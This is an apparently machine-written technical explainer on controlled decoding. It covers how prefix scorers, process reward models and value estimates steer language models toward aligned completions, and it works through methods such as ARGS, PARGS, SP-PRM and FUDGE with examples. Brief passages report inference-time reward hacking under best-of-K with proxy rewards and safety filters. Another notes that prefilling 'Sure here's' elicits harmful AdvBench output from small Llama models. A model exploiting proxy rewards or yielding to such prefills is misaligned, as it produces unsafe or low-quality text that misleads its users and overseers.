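# When a score on unfinished text can validly steer a language model toward aligned completions

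## How scores on unfinished text steer a language model

Controlled decoding is a family of methods for steering a language model as it generates text, without changing the model itself. A second program scores the unfinished response, and the score influences which words come next. Developers use these methods to make responses safer, more helpful or more often correct, and to keep output in a fixed format.

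A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A procedure called the decoder uses these probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it picks an end marker. The prompt is x and the response is y = (y_1, …, y_H), where H is the response's full length. The prefix, (x, y_1:h), is the prompt plus the h response tokens generated so far. The base model, π_ref, is the unmodified language model that proposes the next tokens.

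An outcome evaluator gives a score r to the finished response, which is what people care about. The evaluator may be a reward model trained on human preferences, a safety classifier, or a check that a mathematical answer is right. In the usual formal set-up, it gives no reward until the response is complete. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) set the reward to zero at every token before the end marker. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*. Steering requires an earlier score, which a prefix scorer provides. A prefix scorer is any function that scores unfinished text, however well or badly it does so.

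### Four uses of a score

Suppose a tenant wants a short message to a landlord who has kept the deposit, and the outcome evaluator rates finished messages from 0 to 1 for being both firm and civil. The model has written "Dear Mr Hall, you". For simplicity, assume only three tokens can come next, "still" with probability 0.5, "owe" with 0.3 and "crook" with 0.2. The prefix scorer gives the three extended prefixes 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, respectively. Prefixes that differ only in their last token or block are called siblings, and a steered decoder mostly chooses between siblings.

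**Tokenwise reweighting** multiplies each token's probability by a function of the prefix score and rescales the results to sum to 1. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, write the general rule as π_ref(token) · exp(w · score), where w sets the strength of the steering. With w = 2 the probabilities of "still", "owe" and "crook" become 0.44, 0.48 and 0.08. With w = 5 they become 0.27, 0.72 and 0.01, so the insult is rarer but still possible. Scoring the whole vocabulary at every step takes a lot of computation, so Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, score only the few tokens the base model ranks highest.

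**Blockwise selection** works on longer pieces. The decoder draws K continuations of M tokens each from the base model, keeps the one with the best prefix score, and repeats. Here it might draw "still have my deposit", "owe me £600" and "crook, everyone knows", and keep the second. If M is large enough to cover the whole response, this becomes best-of-K sampling, which ranks finished responses and needs no prefix scorer.

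**Beam search** develops several drafts at once. At each step the decoder extends every prefix it has kept in several ways, scores all the results and keeps the W best. With W = 2, it keeps "you owe" and "you still" and drops "you crook". If the two best prefixes at the next step both begin with "you owe", it drops "you still" too. In mathematical reasoning, each extension is usually a whole step of the argument, and the scorer is a process reward model, trained to grade a reasoning text after each step. The experiments in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) keep four prefixes and expand each into 4, 8 or 12 candidates, so the scorer ranks 16, 32 or 48 at a time. Beam search can also rank prefixes by something other than quality. He and colleagues analyse a version that ranks them by their probability under the base model and uses a reward model only to choose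 among the finished responses.

**Blocking below a threshold** is the bluntest use. A threshold of 0.2 removes "crook" and leaves "still" and "owe" with 0.625 and 0.375. Format enforcement works this way, with a score that is either 0 or 1: the decoder masks any token after which no valid output is possible. The OpenAI API and open-source tools such as Outlines offer it, as Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*. Safety guards tend to stop the whole response rather than replace one token. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a guard that reads the base model's internal activations and outputs a probability for each category of risk at every token. When one of these crosses its threshold, the application can report the text, interrupt it or steer it elsewhere. (A guard's score measures risk, so the inequality flips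 and high scores trigger the block.)

### Why anyone steers this way

A prefix scorer steers a language model without changing its weights. Chittepu and colleagues point out that the alternative, retraining the model, is expensive and that developers may have to repeat it for each application, user population or change in safety requirements. Mudgal and colleagues combined scorers for several rewards while the model was running, and used a scorer with a base model it had not been trained with.

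The other option is best-of-K, which is simple and works well but makes the user wait. For a 1,000-token essay, the decoder must finish all K essays before it can show a word. Blockwise selection with 32-token blocks can show text after the first block. It may also need fewer candidates, up to ten times fewer in Mudgal and colleagues' experiments.

Timing matters more when the goal is safety. Many products stream text to the user as the model writes it, so a verdict on the finished response arrives after the user has read the harmful part. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, explain that a developer whose moderator handles only complete text must either hold the response back, which adds delay, or display it and risk exposing the user to harmful text. A guard that scores the text as it is written avoids this choice, and the slowdown can be small. *PGuard* reports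 a slowdown of 0.82 to 2.26 per cent on a model with 122 billion parameters.

The operator can adjust the strength of steering between requests by changing w, K, W or the threshold, and setting w = 0 restores the base model exactly. However, Hu and colleagues argue that correcting every token can move the text so far from what the base model would write that quality suffers.

### The target distribution

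The usual way to make that trade-off precise is to look for a distribution π over whole responses that maximises

J(π) = (average of r under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far π has moved from the base model. It is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It equals zero when the two distributions are identical and grows quickly when π puts a lot of probability on text to which the base model gave low probability. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that pursuing reward without restraint tends to produce repeated text, sudden changes of language, and tidy-looking mathematics with badly wrong answers. The KL penalty is meant to keep the steered model away from such text, and β sets its strength. A larger β keeps π closer to the base model and reduces the influence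 of the score.

The problem has an exact solution, the target distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective. It rearranges to J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the last term depends on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible choice is π = π*.

An example with two finished messages shows what β does. Suppose the base model writes a curt complaint 90 per cent of the time and a firm and civil message 10 per cent of the time. The curt complaint has an outcome score of 0.2, and the civil message has a score of 1.

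| β | Probability of the better message | Average outcome score | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| no steering | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 2.28 |

Steering only redistributes probability among responses the base model could already write, so a response with probability zero under the base model keeps probability zero however small β gets. For outcomes that are either pass or fail, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) replaces the exponential with the 0-or-1 outcome itself, and the target becomes the base model's distribution restricted to responses that pass.

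π* is easy to write down but hard to sample from, because Z is a sum over every possible response. One correct method is to draw whole responses from the base model and accept each with a probability proportional to exp(r/β), but this can be very slow. For example, if the base model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step and the evaluator passes only a response of twenty 1s, the method needs about a million complete attempts for each success. A decoder with perfect prefix scores would reject every 0 as it appeared and need about two tries per token, or about forty in all. Rohatgi and colleagues prove more generally that token-by-token sampling can take exponentially less computation than sampling whole responses and be just as exact, provided the prefix scores are exactly right. The correct scores depend on the decoder, and in practice nobody can compute them for a real language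 model. Chittepu and colleagues concede that token-level methods, including their own, do not reproduce the target exactly.

Beam search is designed to find a single excellent response rather than to sample from π*, so He and colleagues judge it by regret, the gap between the outcome score of the best response and the average score of the responses the decoder returns. Valid steering therefore means slightly different things for different decoders. A sampler should come close to the target distribution, while a search procedure should come close to the highest outcome score within reach.

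### The evaluator and the prefix score can fail separately

The outcome evaluator may also fail to measure what people want. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, distinguish the proxy reward, which a computer can calculate, from the true reward, which is the quality people care about. Best-of-K picks the candidate with the highest proxy reward, so adding candidates makes it more likely that the winner's proxy reward is far too high. As the number of candidates grows, true quality can therefore rise and then fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) examines the same problem with a safety filter added, where unsafe responses that the filter wrongly accepts join the pool from which the reward model selects.

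In both studies, scoring starts only after the responses are complete, so better scoring of unfinished text could not have helped. The reverse problem also happens. An evaluator may be sound, such as a simple rule that anyone can check, while the prefix scores lead the decoder to bad text. Steering is valid when following the prefix score produces text that the evaluator r would rate highly, even if r itself is flawed. Even a perfect prefix scorer would therefore steer toward bad text if r rated bad text highly.

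### Myopic drift

That link typically fails through myopic drift, in which the prefix scorer rates each step highly but the outcome evaluator rates the finished response worse than another available response. A bad response does not count as myopic drift if the base model could not have produced a better one.

In the tenant example, suppose a prefix scorer rates how polite the text is so far. It gives high scores to "I hope you are well", "thank you for everything over the years" and "I completely understand how busy you must be". Steered by these scores, the model writes a message that is polite in every sentence but never asks for the deposit. The evaluator wanted a message that was both firm and civil, which was possible from the first line.

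Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) show the same thing with an unambiguous rule in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. They had a model continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters, and masked each token that would immediately break the rule. One continuation got stuck at "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". "Mortg" has five letters and so passed the check, but the only natural way to go on was to finish the word "mortgage". Their own method, which keeps several drafts and discards those that prove hard to continue, found "it will buy $100B in debt per month". Both methods applied the same rule, but only the second took account of what would have to come next.

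Drift is hard to undo because most decoders never go back and change earlier tokens. In a case constructed by He and colleagues, beam search with W = 1, ranking prefixes by their probability under the base model, discards the best response at least three times in four, however many samples it draws at each step, because the ranking favors the wrong prefixes. Guards that block unfinished text have no access to the tokens that would follow, and *FreoStream* (2026) reports that such guards often cut off text that touches on a sensitive subject but would have ended harmlessly.

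Five properties of a prefix scorer look as though they might prevent such failures:

- A scorer predicts the outcome if its score reflects how the finished response will fare, rather than how the text looks so far.
- It is admissible if it never rates a prefix below the best completion that the prefix still allows.
- It is self-consistent if the score of each prefix equals the base model's average of the scores of its one-token extensions.
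- It is calibrated if, among prefixes scored p, a fraction p end well.
- It is accurate over long texts if its small errors at each step do not build up into a large error in the finished response.

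## Judging the text so far versus predicting how it will end

A score on an unfinished response can mean two different things. It can grade the words already written, for politeness, harmlessness or correctness. Or it can forecast the score that the outcome evaluator will give once the base model has finished the response. The grade depends only on the prefix. The forecast also depends on what the base model tends to write next, so the same prefix can deserve different forecasts with different base models. (A forecast can concern the average ending or the best possible one, but either way it looks past the words on the page.)

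Most of the time the two agree, since a rude opening usually leads to a rude message. They come apart in some awkward cases.

A response has to name a danger before it can warn against it. Rashid (2026), in *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment*, gives the example of a response that begins "Cheating on an exam". The base model's most likely next word is "requires", but the reward model favors "is", and the steered response goes on to say that cheating is unethical and can lead to expulsion. A scorer that penalized the opening for mentioning cheating would have steered the model away from that response.

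Polite openings can have the reverse problem. "Sure here's" is harmless as text, but after a request for a weapon, harmful output often follows. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) added these words after each request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. Two small Llama models then produced the harmful output 58 and 49 per cent of the time without steering.

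A mathematical solution with a wrong step may still reach the right answer. Suppose a solution contains the line "240 km in 3 hours is 90 km/h", but the base model usually checks its division, so seven in ten completions still end with the correct answer. The forecast chance of a correct answer is then 0.7, even though the line is wrong.

A correct step can also fail to advance the solution. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), human labelers marked steps as negative, neutral (correct and easy to verify) or positive (correct and also a step toward the solution). In an early phase, each solution continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if there were none. Many solutions got stuck in endless runs of reasonable, neutral steps. This was close to blockwise selection with people as the scorer, and in these cases the problem went unsolved even though people had judged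 each step correct.

### What training on finished responses leaves open

Most developers already have a reward model, so the cheapest prefix scorer is that same model applied to half-written text. They train it on pairs of finished responses in which a person has marked one, y_w, as better than the other, y_l. The usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

−log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

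Here σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) is the predicted probability that y_w is preferred to y_l. The network also returns a number for half a sentence, but *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that this number can take any value.

The loss includes only the scores of finished responses, so changing the score of every unfinished prefix would not affect it. The proof treats the score of a text as the sum of its tokens' rewards. Training determines the sum over a whole response but not how that sum is split between tokens, so there are far more unknowns than equations.

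In the extreme case, the last token carries the whole reward and every unfinished prefix scores zero. Tokenwise reweighting then multiplies each candidate's probability by exp(w · 0) = 1, so the decoder writes what the base model would have written until the final token, when the rest of the text is already fixed. Any other constant score would have the same effect, because rescaling the probabilities cancels it. The zeros are still an accurate record of the reward earned so far, since the usual set-up gives no reward before the end marker.

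Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a very similar problem in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. They trained a process reward model on final-answer correctness, using the worst prefix score as the score of the whole solution. The model soon gave a meaningful score only to the last prefix and a trivial value to all the others.

### ARGS

The theorem establishes only what training permits, not what a trained network will do. Because neural networks generalise, a reward model probably scores a prefix somewhat like a short finished response. Those scores might be enough to steer with, and *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) tried using them that way.

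At each step, ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search) takes the base model's k likeliest tokens, appends each to the prefix and computes

base model's score for the token + w · r(extended prefix).

The main version of ARGS keeps the token with the highest total, and another version samples among the candidates. The reward model is trained in the ordinary way, on whole responses. On a set of helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56 per cent compared with always choosing the most likely token. GPT-4 rated the ARGS response as better than or equal to that baseline's in 64.33 per cent of comparisons.

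These gains are real but easy to overrate. Khanov and colleagues measured the 19.56 per cent gain with the same reward model they used for steering. ARGS won or tied in only 54.33 per cent of comparisons with ordinary top-k sampling. The average reward rose with w up to a point, then fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large w favors short-term rewards, which would be myopic drift.

Direct checks of the prefix scores are not encouraging. Rashid and colleagues asked two people which of two cut-off summaries looked more promising, and compared their choices with the reward model's. Agreement was 50, 43 and 50 per cent for summaries cut at a quarter, half and three quarters of their length, against 80 per cent for complete ones. This is thin evidence, since there were only 40 pairs in all. Xie and colleagues got slightly better results with whole-response reward models, which scored the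 opening of the preferred response higher 57 per cent of the time after 5 tokens and 60 per cent after 50.

A weak signal can do harm if the decoder acts on it at every token. Xie and colleagues found that ARGS lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 54.0 to 45.5 per cent for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 61.5 to 55.0 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model.

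### Letting a prefix inherit the label

The obvious fix is to train on prefixes. Rashid and colleagues do this with a method they call PARGS. They cut both responses in each pair to the same number of tokens, assume that the preferred response also has the better prefix, and apply the same loss at every length.

The assumption sounds crude because two responses may begin equally well and differ only at the end. Rashid later tested it by cutting losing summaries at a quarter and at half of their length and having the base model finish each one three times. The original winning summary beat the completions 62 per cent of the time for the quarter-length cuts and 60 per cent for the half-length cuts. Rashid considers the assumption reasonable on average, but the test is incomplete because it doesn't also cut the winning summaries and have the model finish them.

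Inherited labels do turn the score into a forecast. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the score satisfies

σ(r(prefix 1) − r(prefix 2)) = the probability, in the preference data, that a response starting with prefix 1 beats one starting with prefix 2.

The repaired score can mislead because it depends on which endings are in the preference data. Suppose the data contain three comparisons for a question about cleaning products. A warning that begins "Mixing bleach with ammonia" beats a refusal that begins "I can't help". The refusal beats two recipes for toxic gas, which also begin "Mixing bleach with ammonia". That opening wins one of the three comparisons, so its score is lower than the refusal's by log 2, or 0.69. With w = 1, steering halves the odds of the opening that leads to the best response. Rashid uses a dataset with this structure to prove that the repaired score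 can rank a prefix of the best response below another prefix. If the base model usually writes the recipes after that opening, the low score reasonably predicts the average ending. But if the base model writes the warning nine times in ten, the score is wrong, because it reflects the endings that happened to be in the dataset.

### A ratio of two policies

Even a score learned from unlimited data written by the base model itself would not make the decoder sample from the target distribution. Let π_i be the distribution over i-token prefixes proportional to π_ref(y_1:i) · exp(w · r(y_1:i)). This is the target distribution one would get by treating each i-token prefix as a finished response. Rashid and colleagues show that their decoder's next-token probabilities are proportional to

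π_i(y_1:i) / π_(i−1)(y_1:i−1).

The numerator and denominator of this ratio come from two distributions that generally assign different probabilities to the shorter prefix. Sampling from a single target also requires a ratio like this, but both parts come from the same distribution over whole responses.

A small example shows the disagreement. Responses are two tokens long, the base model starts with A or B equally often, and w = β = 1. After A, the reward is 2.2 or 0 with equal probability, and after B it is always 1.1. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, an A response with reward 2.2 beats a B response with probability σ(1.1) = 0.75, and one with reward 0 wins with probability 0.25. A and B therefore win equally often and get the same score, so the decoder leaves each at probability 0.5. The target distribution weights responses by exp(r), which averages (9 + 1)/2 = 5 after A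 and 3 after B, so it gives A a probability of 5/8.

Rashid and colleagues argue that no prefix length is better than the others for defining the right policy. That is hard to accept when the evaluator scores only finished responses, since the full-length target should then define the policy. Their practical argument is stronger. Computing the exact next-token probabilities, like computing Z, requires a sum over far too many completions.

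The table gives the average rewards they report over 100 prompts per task. A separate reward model scored the complete responses. "Controlled decoding" is Mudgal and colleagues' method, which trains its scorer on the base model's own completions.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling, no steering | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
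| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS, taking the top token | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.21 |
| PARGS, sampling | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

ARGS takes the top token, so the fairest comparison is with the version of PARGS that does the same. In that comparison, PARGS's repair clearly helps on summaries but makes no difference on dialogue. With sampling, PARGS's advantage over ARGS on dialogue is still well within chance (p = 0.46). Best-of-10, which never scores a prefix, wins easily on two of the three tasks but requires ten full generations. Controlled decoding does worse than ARGS on every task even though its scorer is the one that predicts what this base model will write, so estimating the right quantity is evidently not enough if the estimate is poor.

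### Two demands on a scorer

Xie and colleagues approach the same problem by asking what properties a good prefix scorer must have. The first is score consistency, which requires that if one finished response scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes also scores at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. Self-consistency instead compares a prefix with its own extensions. They prove that a scorer with score consistency can guide a decoder to the best response, whether the decoder works by tokens, blocks or sentences.

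The demand is too strong to be useful as stated. Suppose "Cheating on an exam" begins both the best response and the worst. No prefix of that length may score higher than the start of the best response or lower than the start of the worst, so all prefixes of that length must tie. A scorer that gives zero to all unfinished text also meets the demand, but it gives the decoder no guidance. The proof therefore works only if the decoder happens to break ties the right way.

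Their second requirement, preference consistency, is that the scorer should agree with human judgments of the prefixes themselves. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 stood in for the humans. This requirement concerns the quality of the text so far, whereas score consistency concerns how the text will end, and the measurements show that the two can differ widely. The 5-token opening judged better belonged to the eventual winner less than 45 per cent of the time, and even at 50 tokens the figure was below 65 per cent.

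Their method, SP-PRM, is meant to satisfy both. It cuts preference pairs at random points and trains on inherited labels, much as PARGS does. A second reward model then scores both prefixes in each pair. SP-PRM drops the pair if the scores contradict the inherited label and otherwise weights it by 1/H, where H is the entropy (the uncertainty) of the second model's preference. Pairs with a clearer preference therefore count for more: a score gap of 0.1 gives a weight of about 1.4, and a gap of 3 gives about 5.2.

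The filter removes the pairs in which the better response starts out looking worse, such as a warning that opens with the danger. Those are the cases where a forecast is useful, but the text got worse without the filter. The recipe for scrambled eggs came out as "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve", and the win-or-tie rate of ARGS on a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 57 to 46 per cent, below the unsteered model's 50. A pure forecast learned from noisy labels may reward odd patterns that no reader would accept, and the grade limits this.

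The next table compares the original reward model with the SP-PRM version on 3-billion-parameter Llama models.

| Decoder | Dialogue, win-or-tie rate (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50.0 | 61.5 |
| ARGS | 56.3 → 57.0 | 55.0 → 61.0 |
| Beam search by token | 61.7 → 62.3 | 63.5 → 66.0 |
| Beam search by block | 68.0 → 74.3 | 65.5 → 68.0 |
| Best-of-16 | 69.0 → 67.0 | 70.5 → 72.5 |

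Most entries improve, and Xie and colleagues put the overall gain in GPT-4 ratings at 3.6 to 10.3 per cent. It is less clear that better forecasting is the cause. Agreement with score consistency after training was only about 55 per cent at 5 tokens and at most 65 per cent at 50 tokens, barely higher than before training. Best-of-16 also improved on mathematics, though it scores only finished answers. With the 1-billion-parameter model, the largest mathematics gain was for best-of-8, which rose from 50.5 to 61.0 per cent. Some of the benefit must therefore come from extra training on mathematical answers. ARGS with the new scorer still did slightly worse on GSM8K than no steering.

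### "No error yet" and "likely to succeed"

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers use the term "process reward model" for a model that judges whether each step is correct, while others use it for one that estimates the probability of eventually reaching the right answer.

Models of the first kind usually learn from the position of the first error. Jia and colleagues label a prefix as erroneous if it contains any logical error, so every extension of an erroneous prefix is also erroneous. Similarly, *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is free of error, so the score can only fall as steps are added. Twenty steps at 0.95 each give 0.36, so a long, sound argument can score below a short, doubtful one.

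What counts as the first error also varies. *LeanPRM* (2026) marks the first step that lacks a justification, whereas the benchmark ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. In *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, an early error does not automatically make the later steps wrong.

Models of the second kind learn from rollouts, which are sampled completions of a prefix. If M of N rollouts reach the right answer, the estimated success probability is M/N. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) distinguishes this soft label from a hard label, which is 1 if any rollout succeeds. One success in eight gives a soft label of 0.125 and a hard label of 1. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a scorer trained on rollouts estimates what the completing model can achieve from a step, not whether the step is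 correct.

The solution that gives the train's speed as 90 km/h has the first-error label "wrong", and keeps it even after the model writes "wait, 240/3 is 80". Its success probability is 0.7 before the correction and rises after it. Suppose an alternative step reads "let t be the time in hours", which is true, but only four in ten completions from it reach the correct answer. A decoder that follows first-error labels keeps the alternative, while one that follows success probabilities keeps the 90 km/h step. Jia and colleagues set self-correction aside in their main analysis, and *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) rules it out by definition, since any solution with an incorrect step must end in a wrong answer.

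First-error labels are better for finding mistakes. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, Jia and colleagues' model had an average F1 score (which combines accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions) of 40.2, against 27.8 for a model trained on rollout labels with the same underlying network. When the two models chose among finished solutions, their accuracy was almost the same, at 55.2 and 53.8 per cent, as expected when there is no continuation left to predict. Neither test had the models choose between unfinished solutions that share the same beginning, so the case for steering with success probabilities rests on the argument above rather than on these results.

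A useless step after a promising start still scores well, so success probability alone does not show whether a step helped. According to *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), Setlur and colleagues (2024) therefore add a term for the improvement since the previous step. This term is zero for a step that changes nothing.

First-error labels are useful for auditing a proof or removing solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, but a decoder needs the probability that a partial solution will end in success. If the outcome evaluator checks only the final answer, that probability will also be high for flawed arguments that tend to reach the right answer. A developer who wants sound arguments therefore needs an outcome evaluator that also checks the reasoning.

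## Average, best-case and soft value: which one the score should estimate

When outcomes are pass or fail, a forecast can be a single probability. Graded outcomes are harder because one prefix can lead to endings with many different scores, which have to be summarized in one number for the decoder. Suppose a response can open with A or B, and the base model picks each half the time. After A, the response ends with a score of 1 20% of the time and 0 otherwise. After B, it always ends with a score of 0.4. Which opening should get the higher prefix score depends on how the decoder will use that score.

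Researchers use three different numbers. Write E[· | prefix] for the average over the base model's completions of a prefix.

- The **average value** is V_avg(prefix) = E[r | prefix].
- The **best-case value** is V_max(prefix) = the highest r among all completions the base model could write.
- The **soft value** is V_β(prefix) = β · log E[exp(r/β) | prefix].

The average values of A and B are 0.2 and 0.4, and their best-case values are 1 and 0.4. At β = 0.2, the soft value of A is 0.2 · log(0.2 · e⁵ + 0.8) = 0.68, and that of B is 0.4. So B ranks higher by average value, but A ranks higher by the other two.

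The soft value always lies between the average and the best case. Let p* be the probability that the base model reaches the best ending from the prefix. Then E[exp(r/β)] is at most exp(V_max/β) and at least p* times that, so

V_max − β · log(1/p*) ≤ V_β ≤ V_max.

The soft value is the score of the best ending minus a penalty of at most β · log(1/p*) for that ending's rarity. For A, this gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.2 · log 5 = 0.678, very close to the true value of 0.683. The penalty vanishes as β shrinks, and the soft value falls toward the average as β grows. The two openings have equal soft values at β ≈ 0.53. Above that, where steering is weaker, B has the higher soft value as well as the higher average.

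### Greedy choice needs the best-case value

A greedy decoder, which keeps the highest-scored token at every step, finds the best response if the scores are exact best-case values. The best completion of a prefix has to begin with some token, so the prefix's best-case value equals the highest best-case value among its one-token extensions. The decoder therefore preserves the initial best-case value at every step, and at the end that value is the score of the finished response. Rohatgi and colleagues make the same point for beam search of any width. In the example, the decoder takes A and then the ending worth 1.

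In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that every prefix scorer should estimate the best-case value. In their counterexample, one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and its sibling always leads to 4. The average values are 0 and 4, so scoring by the average favors the sibling, even though only the first prefix can reach 6. They conclude that the score shouldn't depend on the base model, since steering is supposed to improve that model.

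That is right for a decoder that can pick any token it likes at the next step. But the decoder Rashid and colleagues use adds the weighted score to the base model's log-probability, so rare tokens remain hard to reach. If A in the A/B example ended well only once in a million times, its best-case value would still be 1. A decoder that samples tokens in proportion to π_ref · exp(V_max/β), with β = 0.2, would open with A 95 per cent of the time. It would then almost always end at 0, because the steering multiplies the odds of the good ending by only 148. The average score would be 0.02, a tenth of the 0.2 the base model gets without steering. A greedy decoder has a similar problem if it looks only at a handful of candidates drawn from the base model, since the winning token will almost never be among them.

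### Sampling needs the soft value

To sample from the target distribution, a decoder needs its next-token probabilities. To find them, add up π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z over all responses that start with a given prefix:

π*(prefix) = π_ref(prefix) · E[exp(r/β) | prefix] / Z.

Then divide by the same expression for the prefix without its last token:

π*(token | prefix) = π_ref(token | prefix) · E[exp(r/β) | prefix + token] / E[exp(r/β) | prefix].

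The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the decoder can multiply each token's probability by E[exp(r/β)], which equals exp(V_β/β), and rescale so the probabilities sum to one. Repeating this for each token until the completion ends gives an exact sample from π*.

In the example the multipliers are 30.5 for A and 7.4 for B, so the decoder opens with A 80 per cent of the time. After A, the same rule picks the good ending 97 per cent of the time. The expected score is 0.86, compared with 0.30 for the base model.

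### Pass-or-fail outcomes

If the outcome is 1 or 0 and the target is simply the base model's passing responses, the same derivation works with r in place of exp(r/β). The multiplier is then the average value itself, which is the success probability. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, got there from Bayes' rule:

P(token | prefix, pass) ∝ P(token | prefix) · P(pass | prefix + token).

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the same rule for text that must obey a grammar and identifies it as a Doob h-transform, the standard way to condition a random process on how it ends. If A passes one time in five and B two times in five, a third of all passing responses start with A, so the decoder starts with A a third of the time.

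One of FUDGE's tasks was to write the second line of a rhyming couplet. In one case, the line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth and last syllable. "Clear" would have made sense as the eighth syllable, but the decoder wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth.

The result is exact only if the success probabilities are exact. Yang and Klein note that their method is approximate because a trained classifier estimates the probability and the decoder considers only the base model's 200 most likely tokens. They also warn that scaling the classifier's output, an easy way to strengthen the steering, breaks the link with Bayes' rule. Multiplying the probabilities of several attributes also breaks it when the attributes are not independent. If half the completions of a prefix are firm and the other half are civil, multiplying gives a 0.25 probability that a completion is both, when the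 true probability is 0.

For a pass-or-fail outcome, the best-case value is 1 if any completion passes and 0 if none does, so multiplying by it amounts to masking. If the values are exact, the mask keeps the decoder out of dead ends, but it distorts the distribution. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates this with a grammar that has 17 valid strings, all equally likely under the base model, which masking makes unequal. To construct such a case, suppose the base model writes five binary digits at random and the rule accepts 00000 and every string that begins with 1. Both first digits can still lead to a valid string, so the mask leaves their probabilities at one half each. After a 0, the mask forces four more zeros, so 00000 comes out half the time instead of one time in 17. The success probabilities after a first digit of 0 or 1 are 1/16 and 1, and multiplying by those and normalizing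 gives the correct probabilities for the first digit, 1/17 and 16/17.

### The objective of controlled decoding

Mudgal and colleagues based controlled decoding on the average value, even though they wanted graded rewards and a KL penalty. At each prefix they look for the next-token distribution π that maximises

λ · (average value after a token drawn from π − average value now) − KL(π ‖ π_ref),

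where the KL divergence covers only the next token. This has the same form as the objective for whole responses, with λ in the role of 1/β, and so it has the same kind of solution:

π(token) ∝ π_ref(token) · exp(λ · V_avg(prefix + token)).

They prove that this is the unique optimum, but of a different problem. The average value assumes that the base model writes everything after the next token, so the objective describes a decoder that steers one token and then stops. The average value is the right choice for that decoder. With λ = 5, the decoder opens with A 27 per cent of the time, and if the base model then finishes the response, the expected score is 0.35. Opening with A 80 per cent of the time, as the target distribution does, would give only 0.24.

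After opening with A, controlled decoding also steers the ending and reaches the score of 1 in 97 per cent of cases, so A is really worth 0.97. Because controlled decoding chooses the first token without accounting for this later steering, its expected score is about 0.55, against 0.86 for the target distribution. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge the difference in a remark that calls their formulation "more restrictive than the sequence-level RL" behind the usual methods of training on human preferences. They still judge all methods by reward and KL divergence over whole responses, and note that this favours methods that optimise that trade-off directly.

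The gap widens as the steering gets stronger:

| β (= 1/λ) | Soft value of A | Soft value of B | A's share in the target distribution | A's share under controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 49% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 47% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 51% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 80% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 99% | 12% |

Tuning λ doesn't fix this. The expected score under controlled decoding peaks at about 0.57, near λ = 3.9, then falls toward 0.4 as larger values of λ make the decoder choose B more often.

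*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the general point with a very similar tree. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1, and the right branch gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. As the KL penalty shrinks to zero, steering by average value always leads to the left branch and a reward of 0.1, while steering by soft value leads to the right branch and a reward of 1.

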